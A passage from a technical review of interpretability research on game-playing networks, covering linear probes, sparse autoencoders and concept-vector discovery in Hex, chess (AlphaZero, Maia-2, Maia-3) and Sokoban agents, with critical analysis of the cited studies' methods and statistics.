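Probes for short-term concepts did best in the last layers, and probes for long-term concepts did best in the middle ones. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts need information from the whole board, or that they feed directly into the choice of move. The design of the boards may also explain the result. On a short-term board, an intact bridge completes a winning connection, so "there is a bridge" is almost the same label as "this player is winning". The last layers have to represent who is winning to output the value, so a probe there could score well by detecting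 that alone. Negative examples in which the player wins through some other pattern could test this.

Without using a probe, Lovering and colleagues found that Jones's Hex network had learned the layout of the board from play. The network receives the board as a list of cells, with no information about which cells touch. Lovering and colleagues took the first layer's weights for each cell as a vector and computed the inner products between these vectors. Three-quarters of the way through training, the cells with the highest inner products were nearly always neighbours on the board. The network learned this layout at about the same time as it learned the concepts.

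### Chess on smaller boards

Hammersborg and Strümke probed their 4×5 and 6×6 chess agents for a material advantage, a mate threat, a capturable queen, and being in check. They used the same sparse logistic probes as McGrath and colleagues. A control with random labels scored about zero.

In the 4×5 agent, material became readable first, the queen threat about 30 training rounds later, and the mate threat after about 50 rounds. McGrath and colleagues also found that material mattered early in AlphaZero's training. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that when both sides play almost at random, the player with more pieces is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance, so material is the first thing worth learning.

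The 4×5 game is small enough for a computer to search completely, and perfect play leads to a draw. The trained agent drew nearly all its games, which suggests that it learned to play very well. Yet probes could detect check only weakly throughout its training. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected a strong signal, because check restricts which moves are legal. If the program removes illegal moves from the policy, as AlphaZero does, the network may not need to recognise check. The L1 penalty could also hide the concept, but it did not stop the probes from finding queen threats.

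In the 6×6 agent, probes could detect material and mate threats before the agent had any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and its residual connections, which carry the input forward through random layers. The mate-threat result is hard to interpret because the paper defines a mate threat both as checkmate being available and as the opponent being able to give mate.

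### Labels from commentary, and Stockfish's own network

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) studied Go using labels from human commentary. Lovering and colleagues cite the paper as early evidence that some of the trends they saw in Hex hold in other games. Commentary provides labels for ideas that nobody knows how to program, so it addresses the limitation that the Alignment Forum post raised about the AlphaZero study.

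Labels taken from comments are less reliable than computed ones. Commentators mention what they find interesting, so a position can contain a ladder that no comment mentions. A probe trained on these labels may therefore learn to predict when a ladder is worth mentioning, and even a perfect ladder detector would appear to make errors when scored against them.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied the neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, describes it as a small network that takes tens of thousands of hand-chosen features as input, only a few of which are active in any position. AlphaZero's input, a set of piece planes, is much closer to a plain picture of the board. A linear probe may therefore detect concepts in Stockfish's input that it could not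 detect in AlphaZero's, so a high probe score in an early layer of Stockfish's network is weaker evidence that the network computed the concept.

### A chess transformer tested on unfamiliar openings

The most recent studies use transformers, networks that split the input into tokens and keep a separate activation vector for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens.

The transformers in the rest of this section were trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The 270-million-parameter model in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* learned to imitate a strong engine's evaluations, and Maia-2 and Maia-3 learned to predict human players' moves. Probing them can show whether chess networks encode human concepts linearly, but not whether an agent would discover those concepts through self-play.

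The 270-million-parameter model plays standard chess at grandmaster level without any search, but plays close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Lomasov and colleagues, who wrote the paper, wanted to know whether the model's concepts also fail there. They took standard positions for six concepts from an existing test suite and collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 per concept, which expert players annotated. They then trained probes on standard chess and tested them on both games. The logistic probes had these accuracies:

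| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8% | 72.6% |

In the paper's results, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points across six concepts and three kinds of probe, and by more than 10 points in only 4 of the 18 cases. The paper describes the drop as larger, at 10–20%, and concludes that the model relies on memorised patterns.

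A drop in performance on Chess960 can also come from the probe. In standard games, knight outposts may tend to occur with particular pawn structures. A probe that learned to detect those structures would do worse in Chess960 even if the model recognised outposts equally well in both games.

The logistic probes did even worse on all six concepts when they were trained on Chess960 itself, which should have removed that problem. Lomasov and colleagues infer that these positions are harder for the model to interpret. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe was also fitted to only about 192 positions, with 1,024 activations as inputs, so it could easily fit chance patterns.

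Their other linear method, a sparse concept vector, seems to beat logistic regression by several points, but the two scores may measure different things. The fit looks for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that gives positions with the concept a higher score than positions without it:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\; \lambda\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i^- - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i^+\big)$$

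Here $\mathbf{z}_i^+$ and $\mathbf{z}_i^-$ are the activations for a pair of positions, one with the concept and one without, and $B$ is the number of pairs. This method has no threshold for classifying single positions. If its accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, it will usually be higher than a classifier's accuracy for the same direction. For example, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 75% classification accuracy corresponds to 83% of pairs in the right order.

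The third probe, a small neural network that reads all the tokens, scored lowest on every concept when trained on standard chess. With suitable weights, it could use only one token and behave almost exactly like the logistic probe, so its lower scores must come from the fitting or the small data set and are not evidence against nonlinear encoding.

Another possible reason the linear scores fall in deeper layers is that the linear probes read only the token from which the model estimates a move's probability. By layer 15, that token's activations may mostly encode the chosen move, while information about the rest of the position remains at other tokens.

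### Maia-2: one network at eleven skill levels

Given a position and the players' ratings, Maia-2 predicts the move a person with that rating would play, including mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings because it doesn't represent the relevant concepts or because it represents them but doesn't act on them. They used the same positions at all eleven rating levels, so any difference between levels had to come from the rating.

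Sparse logistic probes for 172 concepts, trained on balanced sets of up to 10,000 positions, averaged about 96% accuracy after each of the network's two transformer blocks. Accuracy hardly changed across the eleven rating levels, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points for a typical concept. Probes trained at the highest level were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, so largely the same directions work at every level.

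The 96% accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper reports no baseline. Of the 172 concepts, 128 are threats on a particular square, such as "the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders". Every positive example has an opposing piece on e5, but many negative examples probably do not. If only a tenth of the negatives have one, a probe that only detects the piece would be right 95% of the time. The piece's location is part of the input and does not depend on the rating, so high and stable accuracy on these concepts may be weak evidence that the network represents threats. This objection applies less to forks, pins and king safety, and the probes for those concepts were just as stable.

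Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into move scores, on positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. For ratings below 1200, the new layers chose the best move in 82.8% of test positions, compared with 14.4% for the original. The final layer is linear, so retraining it amounts to fitting a linear probe for the best move. The result shows that the information needed to find that move is still linearly readable at low ratings, but not that the original network uses this information.

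### Many directions at once: sparse autoencoders

To test use, Jiao and colleagues changed the activations with a sparse autoencoder. A probe finds one direction for one labelled concept. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions without labels by rebuilding each activation vector from a few of them:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

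The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the activations, and each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ is called a feature. JumpReLU keeps a feature's value if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert_0$ is the number of features that are not zero. Jiao and colleagues' autoencoder has 16,384 features for 1,024 activations, whereas McGrath and colleagues' matrix factorisation used far fewer patterns than channels.

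Each feature has a row of $W_e$ that detects it and a column of $W_d$ that writes it back into the activations, so the autoencoder can learn separate encoding and decoding directions for it.

The features have no names, so Jiao and colleagues used labelled positions to match them to concepts:

- Rank. For each concept, they scored every feature by its AUC, the probability that the feature is stronger in a random position with the concept than in a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the feature is useless for detecting the concept, and 1 means it separates the positions perfectly.
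- Amplify. They multiplied the top 1 to 20 features by a factor between 2 and 20, rebuilt the activations and let the network choose a move. They picked both numbers on training positions.
- Probe again. They applied the earlier probes, without refitting, to the changed activations.

They compared this with amplifying randomly chosen features:

| | Original | Random features | Concept features | New final layer |
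|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |

The last two rows cover the ratings at which the original network got a position wrong. Amplifying the concept features made the network find the best move about three times as often at low ratings, which is evidence that its choice of move depends on those features.

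The random features may be too weak a control. An autoencoder leaves most features at zero in any one position, so multiplying a random feature by 20 usually changes nothing. A stricter control would amplify features that are equally active but unrelated to the concept.

When Jiao and colleagues applied the probes again after steering Maia-2, average accuracy had risen by only 0.86 percentage points. They conclude that steering changed how the model used the concepts but barely changed how it encoded them. However, accuracy only measures whether a position is on the correct side of the probe's boundary. If a feature is active mainly when the concept is present, amplifying it pushes those positions further onto the correct side, so accuracy can stay the same while the activations change considerably. Comparing the probes' outputs before and after steering would show how far the positions had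 moved.

### Maia-3: features and attention on individual squares

Maia-3 has one token for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can see where on the board a feature is active. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on two of Maia-3's middle layers. A transcoder takes the input to part of the network and predicts that part's output through a sparse set of features, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature therefore describes a step in the computation, including what triggers it and what it adds to the output. Their version also lets features in one layer contribute to the predicted output of the next.

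The transcoder has 8,192 features. Monroe and colleagues examined the first 20 in each of the two layers and labelled them from the positions and squares that activated them most. The features are in arbitrary order, so taking the first 20 avoids picking only the most appealing ones. Many corresponded to forks, pins and other tactics, and some made sense only when the researchers could see which square was active. They did not measure how well the labels predict a feature's activity on new positions, so a "fork" feature might also respond to many positions without a fork, or miss many forks.

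Litman studied how Maia-3 uses its layers at different ratings. The 23-million-parameter version has 128 attention heads, each of which moves information between squares in its own way. Litman removed one head at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each by the change its head's removal caused. He repeated this procedure at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.

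For knight forks that attack the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper from the lowest rating to the highest. Two late heads accounted for about 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500, while one early head had much the same effect at every rating. Forks by other pieces shifted by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. Blunders also shifted, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so part of the change is unrelated to forks.

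Jiao and colleagues found that concepts in Maia-2 can be read along much the same directions at every rating. Litman's results suggest that the layers that use a concept can still change with rating, at least in Maia-3. A probe that finds forks in an early layer at one rating therefore doesn't show which layers matter most for forks at another.

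## Concept vectors from AlphaZero's search, without labels

Linear probes need labels, and the patterns that matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders find without labels may have little to do with why the agent chose its move. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't know. Nobody could label such concepts, so they used AlphaZero's tree search instead. Each search selects one continuation and rejects many others, and the researchers looked for a direction in latent space along which the selected continuation scores higher than the rejected ones.

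*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *PNAS* as a revised version of an October 2023 preprint. Both versions define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", where "knowledge" means that it helps an agent with a task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. The method keeps each concept vector sparse to exclude irrelevant information, and tests whether the concept is useful by checking that a weaker network can learn from positions the vector selects.

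### The convex programme

The simplest case is a static concept with labels, such as "White has a knight on e5". Let $\mathbf{z}^+$ be the activations for a position with the concept and $\mathbf{z}^-$ those for a position without it. The concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the solution of

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\;\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^- \;\text{ for every pair}$$

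This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. McGrath and colleagues fitted their sparse probes to predict a concept's value, balancing prediction error against an L1 penalty. Here the vector only has to order the two members of each pair correctly, but it must do this for every pair.

Taken literally, the programme has a useless solution, the zero vector. It gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies every constraint, and no vector has a smaller norm. Schut and colleagues print every version of the programme, including those in the preprint's appendix, with "≥" and no margin, and state no condition that excludes zero. They did obtain nonzero vectors, so their code probably adds one, but the code is proprietary. The loss for sparse concept vectors in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* has the same problem, since the zero vector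 makes both of its terms zero.

The usual remedy is to require a margin:

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{z}^+ - \mathbf{z}^-) \ge 1$$

The number 1 is arbitrary, because a margin of 2 would double the length of $\mathbf{v}$ and leave its direction alone.

Take a layer with two units and two pairs of positions, whose differences $\mathbf{z}^+ - \mathbf{z}^-$ are (2, 1) and (1, 0.2). The constraints are

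$$2v_1 + v_2 \ge 1, \qquad v_1 + 0.2\,v_2 \ge 1$$

The solution is $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$. It satisfies both constraints, and no vector with a smaller $|v_1| + |v_2|$ can satisfy the second, because this sum is never less than $v_1 + 0.2\,v_2$. Both units are more active when the concept is present, but the first separates the second pair five times as well, so the programme gives the other unit zero weight. Minimising the sum of squared weights instead would give about (0.96, 0.19), which uses both units.

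### Search preferences in place of labels

To find dynamic concepts, such as White bringing a knight to e5 over several moves, Schut and colleagues run AlphaZero's search from a starting position and take out two rollouts. One is the line AlphaZero prefers, with activations $\mathbf{z}_1^+, \mathbf{z}_2^+, \dots, \mathbf{z}_T^+$ at a chosen layer. The other is a line with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. The programme then compares the two lines at each depth $t$:

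$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\;\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

If the concept matters only for the side carrying out the plan, the researchers use every second position. They also discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

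One rejected line leaves many possible explanations for the choice, so Schut and colleagues add more rejected lines that branch off later. The first departs from the preferred line at the starting position, the next after one move, and so on, usually until five positions before the end. Each line adds inequalities for the same vector. They hope this will reduce noise and make the vector less likely to mix several concepts.

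In the two-unit example, suppose a later branch gives a third difference of (−0.5, 2). Its dot product with the old solution, (1, 0), is −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Including this difference rotates the solution by 40°, to about (0.86, 0.71). A concept vector can therefore depend heavily on which rejected lines the researcher includes.

The extra constraints are still few compared with the size of the layer. With a preferred line of ten positions and five alternatives, the lines differ at 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 positions, which gives 40 inequalities for 16,384 weights. The 40 difference vectors will usually be linearly independent. If they are, some vector satisfies all 40 inequalities, even if any of them were reversed, so the programme would also find a "concept" if the researcher chose the preferred line at random. Evidence for a concept therefore has to come from positions that the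 programme did not use.

AlphaZero may prefer a line because it increases a concept, such as piece activity, or because it avoids increasing one, such as the danger of losing a piece. Schut and colleagues call the second case prophylactic planning and reverse the inequality for it. But reversing every inequality only changes the sign of the solution, since $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$ have the same L1 norm. In the first example, it gives (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0). The solution therefore doesn't show whether AlphaZero is seeking safety or avoiding danger, and the researcher has to decide that from the positions.

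**Concepts that change over time.** Although the vector comes from a sequence, it scores one position at a time. The constraints compare the two lines at the same depth, but never compare a line with its own earlier positions. A concept that scores 5, 4 and 3 along the preferred line and 2, 1 and 0 along the rejected one satisfies every constraint, even though the preferred line steadily reduces it. A concept that first dips and then rises can fail the constraints. In a sound sacrifice, for instance, the attacker may have less material for several moves and more at the end. To look for change, the programme would need constraints on $\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{z}_{t+1} - \mathbf{z}_t)$.

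A concept vector could simply measure how good the player's position is. AlphaZero's search favors lines with better expected results, so such a vector could satisfy most of the constraints, whatever plan the lines contain. Discarding pairs with similar values makes this more likely, because the remaining pairs differ clearly in expected result. A researcher could check by measuring how well each concept vector predicts the value output, or by comparing lines that reach similar values through different plans.

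### Checking the method on known concepts

Schut and colleagues first tested the programme on concepts with labels, where they could tell whether it had worked. They fitted vectors on some positions and counted how often the constraints held on others. At layer 19, Schut and colleagues report these shares:

| Labelled concepts | Constraints satisfied on test data |
|---|---|
| Presence of particular pieces | 0.99 |
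| Themes from the Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 |
| Terms of Stockfish's evaluation | 0.76 |

The Strategic Test Suite is a public collection of chess positions grouped by theme, such as knight outposts or open files.

A random direction would order about half of all pairs correctly, so all three results are well above chance. However, the share of correctly ordered pairs is usually higher than classification accuracy. With bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculation, 76% of pairs corresponds to an accuracy of 69%, and 92% to 84%. The presence of a piece is part of AlphaZero's input, so the 0.99 shows that the programme can recover information that is easy to find. The lower result for Stockfish's terms fits the earlier finding that several of them become hard to read linearly in AlphaZero's last layers.

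The test also showed that the programme needs few examples. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, but a single search yields only a few lines to compare. A sparse fit can work with less data when a few units carry the concept, because the number of examples it needs then depends mainly on how many such units there are and grows only slowly with the size of the layer. This advantage disappears if the network spreads the concept over thousands of units.

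Schut and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect play. In what they call concept amplification, they strengthen a concept by mixing its vector into the activations while the network runs, then let the network solve chess puzzles. Since the length of $\mathbf{v}$ is arbitrary, an edit of this kind needs a step measured against the activations. A general form is

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

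where $\alpha = 0.1$ adds a vector one tenth as long as the activations themselves.

Amplification improved the network's puzzle solving, which supports the claim that the network uses these directions, at least for concepts with labels. The improvement is stronger evidence than a change of move alone, because a disruptive edit would usually make a strong network play worse. However, $\mathbf{v}$ is a decoding direction, so some of the improvement may come from changes to other features.

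### Choosing where to search

To find concepts that people lack, Schut and colleagues needed positions where AlphaZero's play depends on unusual knowledge. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 61% against the weaker, and selected positions from AlphaZero's games where the two policies favoured different moves. The stronger version's choices in those positions reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

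They chose the layers by comparing two sets of activations, one from AlphaZero's own games and the other from grandmaster games. Each set covered 17,184 positions, and AlphaZero's network processed both. For each layer they computed the rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all the activation vectors in the set:

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
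|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues searched layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its two heads, and layer 23, which is in the policy head. They chose these layers because AlphaZero's games span more directions there than human games do, with 412 more at layer 19 (about 5%) and 227 more at layer 23 (about 3%). They treat the number of directions, or rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

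They reject the possibility that AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions, because the rank of the input is slightly lower for those games than for human ones. But two sets of positions can have the same input rank and still differ in how many combinations of pieces they contain. In the earlier example, with a white rook on a1 or e1 and a black queen on a8 or e8, all four positions together have rank 3 on the piece planes. Any three of them also have rank 3, because the fourth is the sum of two of the others minus the remaining one. If a later layer has one unit for each combination, the rank there is 4 for all four positions and 3 for any three. The extra direction comes from the extra position, and the network has the same concepts in both cases.

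A difference in rank also gives only a net count of directions, so the activations from human games may span some directions that those from AlphaZero's games do not. The comparison was a reasonable way to choose layers, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that people lack.

### The first filter: can another network learn it?

The programme produces many vectors, and some fit only the position they came from. To test whether a vector generalises, Schut and colleagues run the search on new positions. They keep as prototypes the positions where the preferred line scores at least as high along $\mathbf{v}$ as a rejected line at every depth, then split these prototypes at random into training and test sets.

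Without a margin, a position can also qualify when the concept has nothing to do with it. A sparse vector gives weight to few units, and ReLU sets many activations to zero. If all the weighted units are inactive in both lines, both scores are 0 and the position formally qualifies.

The prototypes serve as lessons for a student network, an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. For each concept, the student is the latest checkpoint whose preferred move agrees with the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It already knows some chess, but it rarely finds the moves that the concept is supposed to explain. Training then brings the student's policy $\pi_s$ closer to the final network's policy $\pi_t$ on the training prototypes:

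$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x_i)\,\Vert\,\pi_s(x_i)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies give every move the same probability and grows as they differ. After training, the researchers count how often the student and teacher prefer the same move on the test prototypes. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A weak student will learn something from almost any of AlphaZero's moves, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The students taught with prototypes improved much more on the concept's test positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on those positions as AlphaZero did after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training.

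The students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions. This is surprising if the prototypes teach a specific concept, because the second group had practised on the kind of position being tested. The prototypes may be better training material in general, perhaps because they contain clearer plans. To isolate the concept's contribution, one would have to subtract the prototype group's advantage on random positions from its advantage on the concept's own positions.

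The published learning curves start from a student checkpoint taken after 16,000 training steps. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, Kramnik judged that a network at that stage had only a crude grasp of piece values. Such a student could agree with AlphaZero more often after learning fairly basic chess, so its progress does not show that it learned an idea new to a grandmaster.

A better control would replace $\mathbf{v}$ with a random vector, select prototypes for it in the same way and train a student on them. Schut and colleagues say in passing that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but the baseline they report uses random positions. With a random vector, the student would still train on positions where the preferred line scores higher than the rejected one along some direction, so any remaining advantage of the real vector would have to come from its particular direction.

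### The second filter: is it new to people?

For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues use the same two sets of activations as in the rank comparison. A singular value decomposition of each set gives a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from the first $k$ directions of each list:

$$\text{novelty}_k = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

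The novelty score is positive if AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the vector more accurately than the directions from human games. For example, let $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the first direction be $(1, 0)$ for human games and $(0, 1)$ for AlphaZero's. With $k = 1$, the human direction leaves an error of 0.64 because it has no second component. AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of 0.36, so the novelty score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$.

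Schut and colleagues accept a concept only if the score is positive for every $k$ they try. They avoid using all the directions in each set because that would favour the set with the higher rank. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates.

Nearly three quarters of the remaining concepts passed, perhaps partly because of how the researchers found them. Every concept vector comes from positions in AlphaZero's games, so it tends to give weight to units that are active in those positions. AlphaZero's directions are therefore likely to reconstruct the vector better even if the idea is old. A researcher could estimate this effect by extracting vectors for well-known ideas, such as forks, from AlphaZero's games and computing their novelty scores. If many of them passed, a positive score would be weak evidence that a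 concept is new.

The score also depends on how common an idea is. The first directions in each list describe what varies most in the activations, so an idea that every grandmaster knows but rarely gets to use may be hard to reconstruct from human games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may combine familiar ones such as sacrifice and long-term weakness.

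### What the discovered concepts look like

The method returns a vector and a set of positions, but no name or description for the concept. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

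Another concept includes a position where the grandmaster developed his bishop with 9.Be3. AlphaZero first plays 9.Bg5, and after 9...h6 it retreats with 10.Be3. Both lines leave the bishop on e3 with Black to move, and differ only in that AlphaZero's line puts Black's pawn on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nominally 9 points for 6. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but it loses if the pawn is still on h7.

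In a second, quite different position for the same concept, White plays the quiet move 21.Qd2 and later offers a pawn with b4, which opens lines near White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept called the b4 plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues see a common theme of improving the pieces and exploiting weaknesses, but admit that it is not obvious what makes these examples a single concept.

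The two positions may share something that AlphaZero represents and people have no word for. Or they may have little in common except that an unusual move is best and that one vector happens to fit both. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could ask strong players to sort a mixture of prototypes from several concepts into groups. If players who had studied the concepts did this better than players who had not, the vector would correspond to something a person can recognise.

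Schut and colleagues tried to clarify the new concept with a graph linking its vector to the vectors of known concepts. The graph has a positive link from the new concept to White's space, which they take to mean that the plan gains space. It also has a negative link from space to the new concept, which they explain by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. Both interpretations are plausible, but they came after the result, and a positive second link would have been just as easy to explain.

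### Teaching four grandmasters

The final test used people. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, went through three phases:

- They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The puzzles were prototypes, and a move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.
- They saw the same puzzles again, this time with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated.
- They solved four new puzzles for each concept.

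The researchers never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player must count repeated puzzles twice, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions and had only four examples to learn each concept from.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
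| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

For the fourth player's final score the journal version prints 7/15, but the improvement of 6% beside it fits only 7/16.

Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant.

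That standard error is too small for the counts. With eight improvements, three ties and two declines adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.32. At 0.32, a t-test over the 13 concepts gives a p-value of about 0.02, and a larger standard error would give a higher p-value. A sign test, which uses only the 8 improvements and 2 declines, gives 0.11. Both tests also treat the concepts as independent, although four people produced all the results. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

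Differences between the puzzles add further noise. Suppose a player can solve three of a concept's eight puzzles and learns nothing during the study. If the researchers randomly divide the puzzles into two sets of four, the player will do better on the second set half of the time. But random division prevents a consistent bias towards easier puzzles in the second set, and much of this luck should cancel out over 13 concepts.

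A larger problem is that the researchers describe no control group, so we cannot tell whether the players learned the concepts or something more general. By the last phase, the players had seen 12 or 16 of AlphaZero's solutions, many of them quiet or counterintuitive moves, and they knew that AlphaZero's choice was the correct answer. A player could score higher just by considering less natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas and are harder to influence in this way. However, the players missed three quarters of the moves before the teaching phase, which counts somewhat against that argument.

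The experiment with student networks did include a comparison with random positions, and the human study could have included a similar one. For example, each player could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for half of the concepts and then solved new puzzles for all of them. If players improved equally on the concepts they had not studied, the gain would come from practice or from a general feel for AlphaZero's style. This design would need no more grandmasters, but it would leave fewer puzzles for each comparison.

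Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger one. It shows that some of the world's best players miss most of these moves at first and find some of the ideas valuable once they see them. It does not show that the concept vectors were necessary, because the players might have improved just as much by studying any collection of positions in which AlphaZero's move surprises grandmasters, chosen without using its activations.

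The method can also miss concepts because it assumes that each concept is a sparse direction and that a single concept explains a whole plan. Schut and colleagues justify the assumption of linearity by citing successful probes in other networks, and accept that they may overlook concepts that are encoded nonlinearly.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* later fitted similar sparse vectors to a chess transformer, but it used labeled human concepts and no search, so it does not test whether the method can discover new concepts. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, groups the AlphaZero method with studies of language models that also extract directions from contrasting pairs of inputs. It links the method to an argument by Collin Burns, who studied such directions, that methods without labels should still work on systems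 that surpass people.

Outside researchers cannot rerun the extraction on AlphaZero, but they could apply the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation with the same kind of search. They could also repeat the human study with the original puzzles, all of which Schut and colleagues published, and add the missing control group.

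## Probing for plans in Sokoban and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero looks ahead with an explicit tree search. Other agents play well without any search procedure. They may have learned to plan inside the network or to follow rules of thumb that usually work, and their moves alone rarely show which. Researchers have used probes and interventions to investigate this in a Sokoban agent and in the network of Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off.

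### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In these studies, a Sokoban level is an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player can push one box at a time but cannot pull, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable, for example by trapping a box in a corner. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 1 for each box pushed onto a target, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for each step.

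Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers per square in a memory called the cell state, which it updates with convolutions. For every move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, and the cell states carry over from one move to the next.

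The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search algorithm. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. It solves more of the difficult levels if the researchers first make it stand still for a few steps, which gives it three extra ticks of computation per step. Guez and colleagues had seen the same effect and took it as a sign of planning, but extra computation could also help an agent that does not plan.

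Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly. They looked for each of these steps in the cell states.

### Reading a plan from the cell state

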